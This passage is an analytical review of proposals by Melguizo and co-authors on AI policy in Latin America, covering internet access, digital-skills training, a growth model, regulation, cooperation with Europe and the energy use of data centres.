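Interviews point to a pressure on workers that neither source measures. *Voices of change* (2026) draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, managers, unions and business associations in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. It concentrates on highly exposed work, such as call centres, graphic design, journalism and software. Adoption was still limited, but AI was already changing tasks and raising the output that employers expected, which created tension over work intensity and job quality. An exposure study would count a designer who keeps the same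 job as augmented, even if she has to produce twice as many drafts for the same pay.

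## The policies he recommends and the evidence for them

Melguizo wants governments to connect more people to the internet, retrain workers, prepare to regulate AI, work more closely with Europe and favour AI that uses less energy. Only the case for training and the technology to go with it rests on an economic model. He supports the other proposals with comparisons between countries, examples of existing programmes and his own judgement. He wrote nearly all of these proposals with co-authors, so readers can rarely tell which ideas are his.

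### Connecting people while investing in AI

Melguizo told AS/COA that Latin America should not wait until everyone is online before it invests in AI. The published summary does not estimate what the region would lose by waiting. Connecting everyone would mean reaching about 225 million people in the region who have no access to mobile internet, a figure from his later paper with Torreblanca and colleagues. About 45 million of them live beyond the reach of a signal. The rest have coverage but, according to the paper, lack the digital skills to use it.

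By that count, new masts and satellites would help only one in five people who are offline. Yet Torreblanca and colleagues begin their seven infrastructure recommendations with satellite links and with rural networks that development banks, governments and companies would build together. Their only recommendation on digital training is for intermediate users and specialists.

Lack of skills is probably not the whole explanation either, because phones and data are expensive for poor households. In the book on digital skills, Muñoz and colleagues cite 2021 figures showing that one gigabyte of mobile data cost a poor household between 2.7% and 10% of its monthly income, above the ITU's affordability threshold of 2%, and that the cheapest device cost about a third of a month's income in Guatemala and Nicaragua and 84% in Haiti. A family facing those prices needs a cheaper phone before a course,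 but neither the seven recommendations nor the ten in the book include subsidies for phones or data.

Doing both at once is easiest when different people pay for each. A bank can buy AI software while the government extends a rural network. The two goals conflict when a ministry has to choose between, say, a computing centre for researchers and cheap data plans for poor families. Melguizo offers no rule for making such choices, which will be common because the sums needed are so large. The paper gives an IDB estimate of more than $70 billion for infrastructure alone, compared with the $50 billion that AS/COA quotes.

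### Training workers

The book on digital skills contains his most detailed proposals. Its authors start from a problem of vocabulary. The European Commission's classification has 13,485 skills and Singapore's has more than 2,000, so a college and an employer can easily mean different things by the same qualification. Muñoz and colleagues propose a regional standard of 11 skills, adapted mostly from the OECD:

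- Technical skills: programming, data analysis and visualisation, and computer security.
- Soft skills: critical thinking, creative thinking, communication, teamwork, negotiation and presentation.
- General digital skills: digital literacy and the use of digital tools.

Governments would use the list, with help from private job platforms, to compare workers' skills with those employers want. They would also teach programming in schools and run three- to six-month courses in basic digital skills, aimed particularly at older and rural people. Women, who are only 13% of information technology graduates in Chile, would get at least 30% to 40% of places in publicly funded science and technology programmes. A fund and tax incentives would help small firms train their staff, because existing programmes tend to reach firms that already have some digital skills.

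The evidence for these measures is mostly examples. For the basic courses, the authors would build on Plan Ceibal, which has given laptops to Uruguay's pupils and teachers since 2007. They describe what it provides but give no results for learning or later employment. Their figures from Coursera, an online course company, are a reason for some caution about online training. Enrolment in generative AI courses in the region rose by as much as 882% in a year, but the number of professional certificates earned rose by only 17%.

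### How the book estimates the effect on growth

Muñoz and colleagues use a model to estimate the effect of training. In the model, output depends on physical capital, the number of workers and productivity, and productivity depends on technology and two groups of skilled workers. They call people with higher education and soft skills "advanced", and those with higher education and technical skills "experts".

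They measured the shortage of each group using data from the recruitment company Adecco on the skills workers have and the skills employers ask for. They adjusted the gap by assuming that a third of workers change jobs each year, since many people in these data are probably doing so. They then extended the results to 16 countries and estimated shortages of 35.4 million advanced workers and 4.8 million experts.

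The baseline is the IMF's forecast of 2.5% growth a year from 2026 to 2030. If training closes both gaps, advanced workers contribute 0.54 percentage points a year instead of 0.13, and experts 0.61 instead of 0.33. A better balance between the two groups adds another 0.13:

(0.54 − 0.13) + (0.61 − 0.33) + 0.13 = 0.82

The book gives 0.81 (the difference is due to rounding), which raises growth to 3.31% a year. After five years, GDP would be about 4% higher than in the baseline (1.0331⁵ ÷ 1.025⁵ = 1.04). The table compares this with the book's other scenarios. The middle columns show percentage points of growth. They leave out the contributions of physical capital, total employment and unexplained productivity, which hardly change.

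| Scenario | Advanced workers | Experts | Balance between them | Technology | GDP growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 2.50% |
| Close the technical gap only | 0.05 | 0.61 | −0.10 | 0.13 | 2.59% |
| Close the soft-skills gap only | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 2.91% |
| Close both gaps | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.31% |
| Close both and invest $90 billion in technology | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 3.57% |

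Training only experts adds little, partly because they are drawn from the advanced group, which then shrinks. The model also includes a penalty for any departure from an ideal ratio of 2.1 advanced workers to each expert. That ratio is the one that would result from meeting all the demand in the Adecco data, so the extra gain from closing both gaps is partly an assumption.

The book's recommendations fit these results poorly. Closing the soft-skills gap alone raises growth more than four times as much as closing the technical gap alone, but none of the ten recommendations is mainly about soft skills, and several promote programming, data and science. Elsewhere, the authors regret that Latin Americans choose courses in soft skills over technical ones.

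The 4% rise in GDP also depends on how much a course can achieve. The 40 million people trained would be about 12% of the 329 million workers expected in 2030, so each would have to add about a third of an average worker's output (4 ÷ 12). A university degree might add that much, but a course in negotiation is unlikely to be worth as much as a degree. In the simulation, though, soft-skills programmes are enough to move these people, most of whom start with upper-secondary education, into a group made up of graduates.

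The pace is also ambitious. The number of advanced workers would rise by 40 million between 2024 and 2030, instead of 9 million on current trends. That period began a year before the book came out.

Muñoz and colleagues intend their estimates for cost-benefit analysis, but they don't estimate the cost of the training. At $1,000 a person, 40 million courses would cost $40 billion. At $5,000, they would cost $200 billion, less than the $280 billion that a 4% gain would add in one year to a regional economy of about $7 trillion, so the price matters less than whether the courses work.

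The estimate for technology looks too high as well. It has the extra $90 billion in investment raising growth by 0.26 points a year, which would add about 1.3% to GDP by 2030, or roughly $90 billion. The region would get back the whole cost of the investment every year. To raise the money, the authors propose "digital development bonds" that would bring public and private funds into skills and infrastructure. They leave it to international summits to agree on issuing and managing the bonds.

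### Where retraining falls short

Retraining raises output only if employers have a use for the new skills. Where wages are low and firms adopt little technology, a worker may finish a data course and go back to the same job at the same pay. One possible sign of this is overeducation, which usually means having more schooling than the job requires. Torreblanca and colleagues report that between 29% and 43% of the workforce is overeducated in countries such as Chile, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru.

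They also report that employers cannot fill 48% of vacancies in information technology. Both problems can coexist if graduates have the wrong skills, which is the paper's explanation. But weak demand for skilled work would also leave graduates in jobs below their level. Mexico is a good test because the book finds a shortage there of 14.3 million workers with soft skills, two-fifths of the regional total. If Mexican employers need skilled people that badly, it is odd that so many educated people there have jobs that don't use their education.

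Melguizo's proposals answer part of this objection. The fund for small firms and the investment in technology would both raise the demand for skills, and comparing the supply of skills with demand could steer people away from courses that don't lead to jobs. But a tax incentive doesn't help informal firms that pay no tax, and retraining would not reach workers with only basic education, who will still number 109 million in 2030, a third of the workforce.

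The ten recommendations don't address how people would support themselves while they retrain or look for work. A street seller who spends three months on a course loses three months of sales. Portable benefits, which stay with workers when they change employers or move in and out of formal work, would protect people whether or not the training succeeded. They would cost money every year, so a government that paid for them might have less to spend on courses and networks.

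### Regulation

In the same interview, Melguizo spoke of an urgent need for a "coalition of the good" on AI regulation. AS/COA does not explain in its description of the episode who would belong to it or what it would do. He probably meant an alliance of governments with similar values, since he and his co-authors later proposed one for Europe and Latin America.

UNESCO, which he advised, has tried something similar. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and UNESCO then developed a way to assess whether a country has the laws and skills to follow it. Muñoz lists 13 countries and territories in the region that have used the assessment, including Brazil and Curaçao. He says the region's 2024–2025 road map for ethical AI is based almost entirely on the recommendation. It is unclear how much of this was Melguizo's work. A ministry can use the assessment to find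 out what it lacks, but Muñoz concedes that most of the region's initiatives are declarations without legal force, and that the region has no specialised bodies to enforce rules on AI.

Because of this weakness, Torreblanca and colleagues want governments to strengthen institutions, oversight, infrastructure and basic digital skills before they adopt complete AI laws. A law that requires audits of credit-scoring software, for example, does little if nobody at the regulator can carry one out. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* supports this advice, finding that many countries lack the expertise and resources to audit AI systems. Its author, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, nevertheless sees a need for early action and regional cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *AI regulation offers development opportunity for Latin America*.

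Waiting also has risks, because lenders can start using AI to reject applicants long before the regulator is ready. Governments could begin with a narrower law that gives applicants the right to an explanation and a human review. Ordinary courts could enforce it without a team of auditors.

Colombia's Universidad de los Andes (2026) counted 716 AI bills and binding rules in 23 countries and territories of the region by 3 July 2026, more than 80% of them begun since 2023. The total includes bills that may never pass, and it doesn't measure whether regulators have the staff or budget to apply the rules.

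Latin America's digital agenda for 2026 includes a target of six countries in the top category of the Latin American AI Index, the "pioneers", but only Chile, Brazil and Uruguay qualified in the 2024 edition. Even a high ranking does not prove that a national strategy is funded or backed by law.

### Cooperation with Europe

Torreblanca and colleagues wrote their paper for a summit between the EU and CELAC, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, planned for November 2025 in Colombia. They proposed four priorities: connectivity infrastructure, cybersecurity, AI and green technology.

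They want to reduce the region's dependence on the United States and China. Between 75% and 85% of South America's data traffic passes through Miami. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market, and the region has only 41 cloud providers, compared with 308 in Europe. Spanish makes up less than 2% of the data used to train AI models. They want Europe to offer an alternative through cables, satellites and access to supercomputers such as Barcelona's, where Latin American researchers could help train models in Spanish and indigenous languages.

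These comparisons are good evidence of dependence, but they don't show that Europe can reduce it. The authors acknowledge that the same three American companies dominate the cloud market in the EU. Their example of a European alternative to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, is a project in Peru led by the Spanish operator Telefónica, but a footnote lists Facebook as a partner. Access to Barcelona's supercomputer would help researchers, but a small firm that wants a cheap chatbot would probably still choose an American or Chinese one.

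Funding is another difficulty. According to the book on digital skills, the digital alliance between the two regions began in 2023 with €145 million, about 0.2% of the IDB's $70 billion estimate for infrastructure. Global Gateway, the EU's investment programme, has €45 billion for the region until 2027, but this must also cover environmental and social projects. Torreblanca and colleagues themselves call the programme underfunded and say it has attracted limited private investment.

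Cybersecurity may be a better area for cooperation, because governments can share training and warnings without building much. The authors cite World Bank figures showing that reported incidents in Latin America and the Caribbean are growing by 25% a year, faster than in any other region. Some of that growth may come from better reporting.

The EU already accepts the privacy rules of Argentina and Uruguay as equivalent to its own, so companies can transfer personal data there without extra safeguards. The authors expected Brazil to follow. They also say Europe could learn from Chile and Colombia, which have begun to deal with "neurorights", the protection of people's brain data and mental privacy.

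### Efficient AI

In his column for Latinoamérica21, Melguizo calls for standards and research funding for green technology, the fourth priority. Lebdioui and colleagues suggest more practical steps in the UNDP paper behind the column, which they call exploratory. Governments would standardise the region's scattered biological databases so that engineers could search them for useful traits. They would also remove obstacles to research permits and offer grants and tax incentives.

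Alongside the 5.4% growth projection, the paper gives a much lower one of 1.03%, which the column omits. The paper's references include an earlier article on green and digital technology that Melguizo wrote with Manuel Balmaseda and Muñoz for América Futura, a section of El País.

The evidence on electricity is mixed. Lebdioui and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres could use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2026. That now looks far too high, since data centres used about 485 in 2025, according to "AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds" (Enlit World, April 2026). Lebdioui and colleagues also cite a later agency estimate that data centres account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand this decade.

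Local shortages of water and grid capacity are a stronger reason to act. The authors recommend Chile's national plan for data centres, which combines incentives for investors with environmental accountability. Other governments could require data centre operators to publish their water and power use without waiting for breakthroughs in technology that imitates termites or fungi.
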